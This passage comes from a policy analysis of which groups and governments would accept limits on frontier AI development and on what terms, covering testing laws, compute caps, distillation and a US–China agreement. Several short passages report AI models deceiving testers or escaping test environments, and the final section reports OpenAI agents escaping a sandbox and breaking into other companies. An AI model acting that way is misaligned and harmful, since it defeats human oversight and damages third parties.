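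Some of the companies' conduct also fits the accusation. A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October 2026. According to Tech Trenches, it would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and critics said these included parts of a California law that Anthropic had endorsed. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only to prevent an imminent disaster. Anthropic said it would change the language on state laws. Earlier, the White House briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI while planning its review of new models. Alberto (2026) infers in *How Anthropic Courted Trump* that the White House probably left out the rest of the industry.

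However, the law Amodei now proposes would apply only to laboratories at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. He says Anthropic gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. The company's public positions have also made it enemies. Its prospectus lists investigations, lost government contracts and visa trouble for its staff as possible consequences, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

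Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it of gambling with people's lives, may be the most useful witness. He had little reason to flatter his former employer, but he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone and that this was not a marketing stunt. In *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, Mok (2026) quotes a senior Anthropic scientist who agreed with Coxon. Mok thinks the fear is real but that competitive, financial and political motives also matter. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated".

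Sincere people can still propose rules that suit their employer, and a rule that benefits a company can still work, as the ozone treaty did although DuPont profited from it. A bill's details are probably a better guide than its sponsors' motives to whether it would protect large companies. It is more likely to do so if it covers small models, charges everyone the same fee or leaves testing to people close to the companies being tested. Sacks makes this last complaint about METR, an evaluation group that he says has ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

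A company that only wanted to keep American start-ups out of the market would need a law at home and would gain nothing from a Chinese one, so asking for limits on China as well is slight evidence of sincerity. But such a request can also be an excuse for doing nothing. Tech Trenches called Anthropic's earlier offer to slow down if every rival did the same "a pledge that never has to be kept".

Fear of China does not easily explain Sacks's own position. In a September 13 post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI to go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, since their two companies set the pace. He wrote that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement, but he did not ask the companies to wait for China. He objected to a government approval process and to any relaxation of antitrust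 law that would let the companies coordinate, and a Chinese promise would address neither objection.

### Developers of open-weight models

Duties that apply when a model is released fall hardest on developers of open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it after an accident, but one that has published the parameters cannot recall the copies. Regulators would probably insist on stricter tests before an open-weight release because they could not reverse it afterwards.

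Many businesses now depend on these models. Yeni Şafak reports that they processed more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April, although Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there. A strict release rule would therefore also hurt customers who want a cheap model they can run themselves.

Start-ups and their backers fear the US government at least as much as China's. The investor Marc Andreessen says Biden administration officials told him AI would be left to two or three big companies working closely with the government, and told him not to fund AI start-ups. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) repeats the story, which rests on his account of private meetings.

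If China tested its open models too, their American competitors would face somewhat less competition from cheap Chinese models, but they would still have to pay for their own tests. A cap on training compute could suit them better than testing, because developers that train below the cap could carry on as before while the leaders could not scale up further. So a developer of open-weight models might reasonably fight a testing law and accept a cap, while a leading closed-model developer did the opposite.

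### Chip makers, cloud companies and investors

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, opposes slower AI development, which would reduce demand for his company's chips. In August 2026 he said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. In September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026). CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* reports that he wanted AI to advance "as fast as we can". But he added that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*.

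A cap that also bound China would not help Nvidia, since Chinese developers would need fewer chips as well. The agreement would have to include something else that Nvidia wants, such as permission to sell more chips in China, which Anthropic and OpenAI would resist.

Cloud companies have some protection for now. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's "regardless of actual usage", as thezvi notes. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports up to $120.5 billion more for capacity from SpaceX's AI business, or about $3.1 billion a month once it is all available. If a cap left some of these machines idle, Anthropic would have to keep paying, and the cloud companies would lose only when the contracts ended.

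A limit on the size of training runs might not leave the chips idle, however, because companies could still use them to serve customers. Suppliers would lose much more from a limit on data centres, which would restrict every use of AI.

Several suppliers also have interests on both sides. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, and Google and SpaceX build frontier models. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, endorsed Amodei's call to slow down while SpaceX was renting computers to Anthropic for faster AI development.

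Investors have a great deal at stake. AI shares accounted for nearly three-quarters of the gains in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, in the first ten months of 2026, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). A limit that made share prices fall would therefore hurt many people who have never bought an AI company's shares directly.

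Some investors would still prefer a mutual limit to an unlimited race. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on venture capitalist Albert Wenger's blog Continuations, proposes that the United States and China cap the electrical capacity of new data centres. Wenger argues that no laboratory can slow down alone, but that all of them would gain if they spent less on racing while customers learned to use existing models. He expects share prices to fall, and thinks it better that they fall now than after more borrowing. His argument is more convincing for developers than for their suppliers, because Nvidia loses revenue when developers spend less on chips.

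Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning that news spread of its decision to delay training its next model by six weeks. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the delay. Still, the rise suggests that investors did not regard the delay as a disaster.

### Defence agencies and members of Congress who worry about China

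Defence and intelligence agencies gain from testing because they learn early what new models can do to American computer systems. They stand to lose more from a training limit. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin (2026) writes that a country at the frontier has an advantage in areas including intelligence collection, autonomous systems, cyber operations, planning and logistics. He expects democracies to comply with an agreement openly while authoritarian states treat compliance as optional.

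That is fear of the rival, and reliable verification should reduce it. But inspections would also expose some of the data centres that the agencies use. No American defence agency appears to have said publicly whether it would accept a training cap that China also observed. The Pentagon has shown that it dislikes restrictions on how it uses AI. It labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow its tools in certain offensive operations, as Newsbeast reports.

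Legislators who cite China may fear falling behind or want to stay ahead. The difference matters only once a commitment binds both countries. Koonin expresses both concerns. He calls regulation that slows the West "without equivalently slowing others" a strategic surrender, which suggests he might accept an equal slowdown. But he also sees keeping the US lead as a goal in itself, and an equal compute cap could let China catch up.

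One way to tell the two kinds of legislator apart would be to ask whether they would accept a cap that both countries obeyed and under which China caught up within three years. A legislator who only feared being overtaken could accept it, but not one who believes, as Trump put it in September, that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The second legislator could more easily accept a waiting period of equal length in both countries, because it slows both without setting a ceiling at which the follower catches up.

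### State laws and campaign money

AI companies and their backers have spent more political effort on state laws than on any treaty. California and New York require developers of frontier models to publish safety information, among other duties. Trump issued an order against state AI rules in December 2025 and asked Congress for a single national standard in March 2026. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the main features of the state laws nationally and then preempt, or override, the state laws on the same subject. Amodei now says that a federal law should be a minimum that states may exceed.

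Preemption was a key point of contention between two networks of political committees in the 2026 elections, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Leading the Future supports one national framework, and its donors include Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter oversight. Half of the $80 million raised by its main organisation came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). OpenAI's president and Anthropic funded opposing campaigns while the heads of both companies said they wanted to slow down.

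The fiercest contest was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost his congressional primary in June. Public First did better in November, when voters elected Scott Wiener, the author of California's law, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 10 of Public First's 17 candidates won, as did 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future. Leading the Future's record is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates had safe seats.

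Leading the Future also became more cautious during the year. The Intercept analysed campaign records and found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general elections, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation in September, according to *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* (Daily Caller News Foundation).

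Competition with China does not explain this fight well. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that critics of state rules say such rules could stifle innovation and cede growth to China. But publishing a safety plan barely reduces the American lead. Leading the Future mainly objects that companies would have to follow a patchwork of different rules, and a matching law in Beijing would not remove that burden from its backers.

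State laws could even help a reciprocal agreement. American banks and exporters wanted foreign rivals bound because they faced rules at home, and state laws are the closest thing AI developers have to such rules. If Congress overrode the state laws and put little in their place, developers would have less reason to ask for common rules with China. A federal law that replaced them with strong duties would preserve that reason and give a president something definite to offer Beijing.

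### Workers, neighbours of data centres and safety organisations

Opponents of data centres did well in November. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas after appealing to voters' unease about data centres. Greg Casar, who chairs the House's progressive caucus, said that the new Democratic majority must protect jobs and lives from "AI billionaires". HR NEWS notes that resistance to data centres stems more from electricity bills than from fear of superintelligence.

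These groups do not need China to act first. A Chinese limit on data centres would not lower an American family's electricity bill. Families worried about their bills would support an American limit on the number or size of data centres, but a cap on individual training runs might disappoint them, since companies could keep building data centres to serve customers. The cap might also disappoint people who fear for their jobs, since existing models might be enough to replace them. Construction workers who build data centres would lose work under any limit that reduced building, whether or not China adopted a similar one.

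Safety organisations want international limits more than anyone else, but they disagree about who should move first. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, wants a treaty that China would also sign, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The Center for Humane Technology wants to start with technology for checking compliance, because it thinks Washington and Beijing cannot otherwise trust each other's promises. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States to pause first to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland (2026) sets out this plan in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years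 of slower work, far longer than the American lead allows.

For most of what safety organisations request, the order hardly matters. Astral Codex Ten estimates that these organisations' concrete demands, excluding a pause, would weaken the United States' position in the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. This rough figure proves little, but it agrees with the earlier finding that the competitiveness objection to testing is weak.

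### People who would benefit later

The people who would lose most from a long delay may be those whom better AI would cure or make richer. Koonin argues that giving up nuclear weapons took away nothing that most people could see, but giving up AI development would mean worse cancer diagnosis, slower drug discovery and lower harvests. Doctors, farmers, teachers and programmers would have a reason to object. He concludes that even if governments signed an agreement, no administration could keep to it indefinitely. This is a serious challenge to the case for reciprocity, because Congress might approve a limit in return for a Chinese promise, and the limit could still be unpopular five years later.

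In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He nevertheless asks for slower progress, because he thinks it would still bring the cures while giving safety work time to keep up.

Koonin may overestimate how hard the people who would benefit from future AI models would fight a limit on them. He attributes the failures of climate policy to costs that fall on identifiable groups and benefits that are vague, distant and widely spread. The benefits of future AI models are also distant and widely spread. A patient whom a model might cure in 2032 does not know it yet and will not lobby for it, just as the people who overpaid for shoes seldom lobbied against the shoe tariff. By Koonin's reasoning, chip makers and cloud companies should be a greater threat to an AI limit than patients.

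Patients do organise when they know what they are waiting for. In the late 1980s, people with AIDS campaigned successfully for faster access to experimental drugs. A limit that held back a finished medical model would meet similar resistance, and one that withdrew a model doctors already used would meet more. A limit on training a model that does not exist yet would meet less, at least at first, since everyone could keep the models they had. If Wenger is right that companies are years away from making full use of current models, most users would lose very little from a delay of two or three months. Koonin's argument is much stronger against a halt lasting decades.

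Koonin does not consider that a matching limit abroad would remove one possible source of anger among American patients. If only the United States slowed down, they might see Chinese hospitals offering treatments they could not get. If China slowed down too, they would not face that comparison, although the cures would come just as late.

He also argues that public hostility to AI will not sustain limits on development, because it is aimed at how people use AI and at its energy needs. The November elections partly support him, since much of the anger was about data centres. They fit less well with his picture of a broad and vocal public in favour of AI. Two-thirds of voters said in an exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good.

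### Different measures, different allies

The leading closed-model developers, safety organisations and probably the security agencies would support a testing law. Chip makers and cloud companies would have little reason to oppose it. Developers of open-weight models, investors in start-ups and people who share Sacks's distrust of government approval would oppose it. China's conduct would matter little to these opponents, so supporters of testing would do better to offer concessions at home, such as exemptions for small developers and government-funded tests.

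Safety organisations would support limits on training even without a Chinese commitment, and opponents of data centres would too if the limits reduced construction. Chip makers, cloud companies and many investors would object even if China agreed. The leading developers, the security agencies and the legislators who fear that China will overtake the United States would be undecided, and a verified Chinese commitment could persuade many of them to support the limits.

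A single bill that combined testing with a compute cap could unite the opponents of both. Start-up investors who dislike testing would join Nvidia, which does not object to testing but would lose sales under a cap. Making the whole bill wait for a matching commitment from China would also delay testing, which already has enough support.

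## Why the United States, China and other states want different terms

A Chinese commitment might persuade some of the Americans who oppose limits on training, but China's government has to want the agreement too. Because the United States is ahead, the same rule can set one country back far more than the other. The difference depends on the size of the US lead, and estimates of that lead vary widely.

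### How far ahead the United States is

Most estimates compare test scores and convert the difference into time. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In the spring of 2026, CAISI ran nine tests, in fields from mathematics to cyber operations, and put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) counts the days since the public release of the first closed model to match the best Chinese open-weight one. By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3 because no better open-weight model had appeared.

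These figures probably understate the lead because they use public release dates. Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead for this reason.

The lead also varies by field. In July 2026, American and British government testers examined Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). But the Chinese developer Z.ai later reported that its GLM-5.3 had slightly outscored Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of finding software flaws, according to Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race*.

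Reports of a gap of only 2 or 3 percent use a different measure. The Next Web (2026) cited a 2.7 percent gap in March from Stanford University's AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent in October. Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where people see two models' answers and vote for the better one. The top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model 1,464, a difference that means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. That is a small gap in everyday usefulness, but it is weak evidence of which model is better at a long and difficult task, such as helping to build its successor.

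President Trump gave a much larger estimate of the American lead. In late September 2026 he told reporters that it was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two years, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel*. He did not explain the estimate. If he is right, a 90-day waiting period that only American companies observed would use up at most an eighth to a quarter of the lead, compared with a quarter to a half on Amodei's estimate. Trump still concluded that the United States should not slow down. David Sacks put the lead at only six to nine months and reached the same conclusion because "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

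Widening the American lead may never make Washington comfortable with a limit if a large lead and a small one are both reasons not to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks the obstacle is anxiety more than difficulty measuring the lead, because people who accept that Chinese models are behind then point to China's electricity, data or talent. But abundant electricity is little use without advanced chips, and 87 of 100 leading Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025.

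The United States has a larger lead over China in computing power than in AI models, and the lead in computing power will probably last longer. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026, from customs and production records, that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compares only the leading developers and gets 16 to one, according to ChinaTalk.

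China's own chip industry is unlikely to close this gap soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres. The centre has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

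### How equal limits have unequal effects

A made-up example shows how much the form of a limit matters. The leader's largest training run uses 8 units of compute and the follower's uses 1. Without a limit, both double every six months, so the follower is three doublings, or 18 months, behind. The table lists each country's largest run, with the leader first.

| Rule | Now | After 12 months | After 24 months |
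|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 8 and 1 | 32 and 4 | 128 and 16 |
| Both may use up to 8 | 8 and 1 | 8 and 4 | 8 and 8 |
| Both freeze at their present level | 8 and 1 | 8 and 1 | 8 and 1 |
| Both grow at half speed | 8 and 1 | 16 and 2 | 32 and 4 |

An identical cap stops the leader immediately but does not affect the follower until it catches up 18 months later. A freeze at present levels keeps the follower at an eighth of the leader's compute for as long as the agreement lasts. Washington would therefore prefer the freeze and Beijing the cap, although diplomats could describe either as equal treatment.

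If both countries slowed to half speed, the American lead would double from 18 months to 36, measured by the time China would need to reach the current American level. Chinese negotiators would probably notice this, even though the slowdown looks like a compromise because both countries still advance and the ratio between them stays the same.

Real training runs have differed even more than those in the example. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, the American company xAI used about 5×10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, and Alibaba used about 1.5×10²⁵ for Qwen3-Max. A cap of 10²⁶ operations would have ruled out Grok 4 but allowed Alibaba a run more than six times as large as the one for Qwen3-Max.

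Governments already use that number, though not as a cap. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), South Korea's AI law uses roughly 10²⁶ operations as a reference point for models that deserve closer scrutiny, a Chinese standards body has a special tier near that level, and the sponsors of a draft American bill want a comparable threshold. A duty to test models above the threshold would also affect American companies first, but it would cost them much less than a ban.

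Compute is only part of the American lead, and Chinese developers could go on learning American methods even under a freeze on compute. Epoch AI notes that several developers released reasoning models soon after OpenAI released the first one, and that a small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months despite limited public information.

### Chips, copying and the American lead

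The United States tries to protect its lead by restricting sales of advanced chips to China and by stopping Chinese companies from copying its models through distillation. Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that it has many legitimate uses, such as making a smaller version of one's own model. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

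On September 8, 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to extract the output of American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation "groundless" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The alleged copying involved about 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February and another 151 million in a campaign attributed to Alibaba in September, according to ChinaTalk.

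Judging by how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, a 16-to-one compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that copying through distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months. The estimate rests partly on DeepSeek's published experiments, and ChinaTalk admits that the evidence is scarce. ChinaTalk thinks followers gain somewhat more than this, because they can also buy training data more cheaply a few months later and adopt methods that American companies have already proven.

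If this is right, an American slowdown would slow China as well. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese companies would get their material to copy six months later, so the gap might hardly change. American companies could also give up a good deal of compute. If a 16-to-one compute advantage is worth a 13-month lead, each halving of American compute would shorten that lead by a little over three months. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

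That is a serious challenge to the competitiveness objection, but its strength depends on the measure. It is strongest for a delay before release. It is weak for the waiting period that Amodei proposed, because customers could use the new model during the wait, so Chinese companies could start copying it immediately while the American developer was not yet allowed to use it to build a successor. In a long halt, Chinese developers would eventually catch up. They might then advance slowly, with far fewer chips and nobody to copy, which could reassure a legislator who fears being overtaken but not one who wants to stay ahead.

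Copying may also become harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have reduced the data that copiers obtain by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects copiers to find ways around them. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* estimated that such defences and tighter American chip rules could widen the gap to as much as nine months. If these measures succeed, Washington would have more time for safety work, but American restraint would slow China less because Chinese developers would depend less on American releases.

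### Unequal terms that both might accept

Negotiators could try to balance the sacrifices instead of making the rules identical, for example by setting different waiting periods. If American developers waited 90 days before using a new model to build the next and Chinese developers waited 60, China would gain up to 30 days with each generation of models. A seven-month lead would last at least seven generations, or three and a half years at two generations a year. Americans might accept this if they thought their own models, being the most capable, posed the greatest danger, but it would be hard to defend in an election.

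A rule that depends on what a model can do would be easier to defend. The United States and China would each promise to wait once one of their own models could, for example, carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. The promise would be the same, but American companies, with a seven-month lead, would wait alone for the first seven months. The more dangerous the ability that triggers the wait, the easier it would be to explain why the country that has it should wait first.

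The United States could also offer China chips in exchange for accepting inspections. On IFP's figures, doubling the compute of China's leading developers would shorten the American lead by about three months. Renting China computing power in data centres elsewhere would be safer than selling it chips, because Washington could not take back the chips but the data centres' owners could cut off access if China broke the agreement. Some data centres in Asia may have room. According to Tom's Hardware, the Commerce Department has tightened its rules on renting to Chinese customers there, which has left data centres with spare capacity and has reportedly forced Z.ai to postpone releases.

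It is unclear whether Beijing would admit inspectors in exchange for chips. Chatham House believes China cannot agree to give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Beijing also wants to depend less on American suppliers. Its regulators have told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Chinese companies evidently still want American chips, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled ones made up about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. An offer of chips might therefore appeal more to the companies than to the government, which would have to admit the inspectors.

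Noahpinion argues that China would be much more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States were comfortably ahead. That may be true of rules on testing or accidents, which place little burden on the country that is behind. On training limits, a larger US lead makes an equal cap more attractive to Beijing and a freeze less attractive. It would also make Washington favor a freeze more strongly, so it could widen the two governments' disagreement over terms.

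### China's objections and its existing rules

Lim and Kok report that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. Amodei's plan gives it grounds for suspicion because, alongside pacing, he wants to block chip sales to China and restrict unauthorised distillation. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express in September 2026, expects Beijing to judge such proposals by their effect on competition as well as on safety. According to Astral Codex Ten, PauseAI argues that China should want a treaty that reliably stopped everyone else. That argument is more plausible if the treaty leaves China room to catch up first.

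Strict tests before an open-weight release would hinder the way Chinese developers usually win customers, while most leading American developers could comply without changing how they sell. Most leading Chinese developers release their best models as open-weight, which has made them popular abroad but brings in little revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together take in about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

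China already has binding rules on AI, but they mainly cover services to the public. Under its Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, a company may have to pass a security assessment and register before it offers a model to people in mainland China. Regulators can also inspect the training data and algorithms. In this respect Chinese law goes further than the voluntary American reviews. But Zhao says simply publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service. China would probably need a new rule to close that gap if it promised to test every frontier model before release.

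China has only guidance, not law, on the dangers of training itself. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which the national standards committee TC260 released, covers models that improve themselves, deceive their testers or break out of test environments. Under the framework, developers should check safety during training, but independent evaluators do not get the legal right to follow the training that Amodei proposes. The framework also gives American officials no Chinese law to match a waiting period or a compute cap, though it shows that Chinese experts worry about many of the same dangers.

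### Who would have to agree in China

Little public evidence exists about the domestic politics of a limit. No Chinese ministry or leading AI company appears to have said whether it would accept a cap or waiting period that also bound the United States, so outsiders have to guess their positions from their interests.

The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates online services, may be the most likely supporter. In September it called for vigilance over frontier models that escape controlled environments, and a testing law would probably add to its powers. The officials in charge of spreading AI through the economy might not mind a cap either. Kyle Chan's April 2026 testimony to a House committee described national programmes to bring AI into manufacturing, health care and government services. Many of those uses need cheap, reliable models more than the largest ones. The military and security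 agencies, which Chan says have long sought AI for attack and defence, would have the same reasons as the Pentagon to keep inspectors out.

Chinese developers would probably welcome a cap that stopped their American competitors first, and resist a freeze. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but investors valued it at $65 billion in July 2026, according to CAISI (2026), so it has to promise growth. Zhao warns against assuming that financial pressure always makes companies move faster, since a company that cannot pay for computing power may postpone training anyway. Huawei might oppose any deal that brought in American chips, because the export controls have removed much of its foreign competition in China.

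Some Chinese researchers favour cooperation on measures more modest than a cap. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system for AI incidents would not require the two countries to trust each other first, because it rests on shared vulnerabilities. The Shanghai AI Lab, working with the consultancy Concordia AI, has published a framework that calls for tests of extreme risks before release, according to GCSP. It is hard to tell how much such researchers influence national security decisions.

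In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress formally ratifies important treaties, but in practice it does not overrule the Communist Party's leaders, who would settle the matter beforehand with ministries and the military, out of public view. China would therefore run little risk of involuntary defection, in which a government signs an agreement but cannot get it ratified. It does have to fear that the US Senate will reject a treaty the president has signed.

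Once an agreement is in place, China could have difficulty getting local officials to enforce it. Cities and provinces compete for AI companies and might protect a favourite. In the 2010s, officials in some northern provinces under-reported air pollution to shield local industry until Beijing sent its own inspectors. The central government might need to send inspectors to data centres too.

Secrecy also makes Chinese negotiators' claims about their domestic limits harder to verify. If an American president says that 40 senators oppose a deal, Chinese officials can check. If a Chinese negotiator says that the army will never accept inspections, American officials cannot easily tell whether this is a real limit or a bargaining position.

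### What other states would gain or lose

Most other countries have no frontier developer to restrain. A limit on the United States and China would make them safer with little harm to their own companies, but they would wait longer for better models. Chatham House finds that middle powers worry more about getting access to frontier AI than about regulating it.

The European Union has already imposed extra requirements on the most capable general-purpose models, so its developers would benefit if American and Chinese developers faced similar requirements at home. A compute cap would also give European companies, like Chinese ones, time to catch up. But Chatham House describes Europe as retreating from safety towards competitiveness, partly because it fears an American backlash. France and Germany had earlier lobbied to weaken the rules for the models on which other AI products are built.

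Britain's main asset is its AI Security Institute, which tested Kimi K3 with CAISI. Because Britain has skilled testers and no leading developer of its own, it could serve as an outside evaluator for an agreement. But Beijing might doubt Britain's neutrality, since the institute already examines Chinese models jointly with the US government. The British government also promised to regulate AI, but according to Chatham House it has concentrated on attracting American investment instead.

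There is less evidence about what the Gulf states want. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has published a framework that requires stricter checks as a model's capabilities cross set thresholds. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia have invested heavily in data centres, so they would lose from a limit on building them. But they could gain from a cap that bound only the United States and China, because developers might move training to the Gulf. The United States could discourage this fairly easily, since the Gulf data centres run largely on American chips.

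Countries that supply the chip industry would lose sales under almost any limit on training, and they also have the most leverage. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI (2026), and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 without foreign memory chips. South Korean companies are the largest makers of that memory. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, so they are unlikely to threaten to cut off its supplies. The United States has also organised suppliers into a coalition called Pax Silica, which Chatham House describes as based on supply-chain security and economic advantage. The suppliers' leverage is therefore much more likely to constrain China than the United States.

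### Could other countries make market access conditional?

Europe, Britain, Japan, South Korea and others could together bar frontier models from their markets until they pass agreed safety tests. American and Chinese developers would face the same rule there, so neither could complain that the other was exempt. Developers that already had to test for foreign customers might then stop opposing a similar law at home, or even ask for one that bound their competitors, as American exporters did with bribery laws.

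The coalition would be hard to hold together. A member that shut out the best model would put its own companies at a disadvantage, and the developer could offer early access to any member that let the model in. Chatham House notes that other countries have not followed the EU's AI rules as Brussels had hoped, and that many have turned to bilateral relationships with Washington or Beijing instead. The United States could also threaten tariffs. People could still download untested open-weight models whatever the law, though a ban would keep those models out of banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses.

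Such a coalition could enforce testing requirements more easily than limits on training, because its members can examine a finished model but cannot tell from the model alone how long its developer waited or exactly how much compute went into it. The coalition might not need to be very large to enforce testing, because a developer that had already paid to test a model for Europe would have little reason to sell an untested version elsewhere.

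## What companies and governments have offered each other

Other countries could use access to their markets to get frontier models tested, but only developers and their home governments can slow training. In 2026, several of these developers and governments said publicly what they would do and what they wanted others to do first. Companies made bolder offers than governments did. The American and Chinese governments agreed on smaller measures, and neither publicly offered the other a limit on training.

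### Anthropic's condition

On June 4 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how far the company had automated its own research and what it would take to slow down. If developers could verify each other's conduct, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to agree to stop under the same conditions.

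This pledge is conditional, and Anthropic said only that it "expects" to pause, which is not a promise. It also left open what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would settle disputes. Anthropic said it could pause alone immediately, but that this would mostly change which company was in front. It also warned that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who secretly continued could take the lead.

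The condition gets harder to meet as more developers have to join. Suppose Anthropic had to rely on six others, each with an independent 95 percent chance of keeping its word. The chance that all six would do so is 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent. That is just below the 75 percent a government needed in the earlier assurance game before it would hold back.

Dawn reported that rival companies OpenAI, xAI, Alphabet, Meta and the French developer Mistral had no immediate response to the offer. Goldstein (2026) noted in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that Anthropic's discussion of a pause never mentioned China, which he considers perhaps the greatest barrier to one. He thinks Beijing is interested in safeguards largely because they would reduce America's lead.

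### A petition for the means to slow down

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. He later said that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt.

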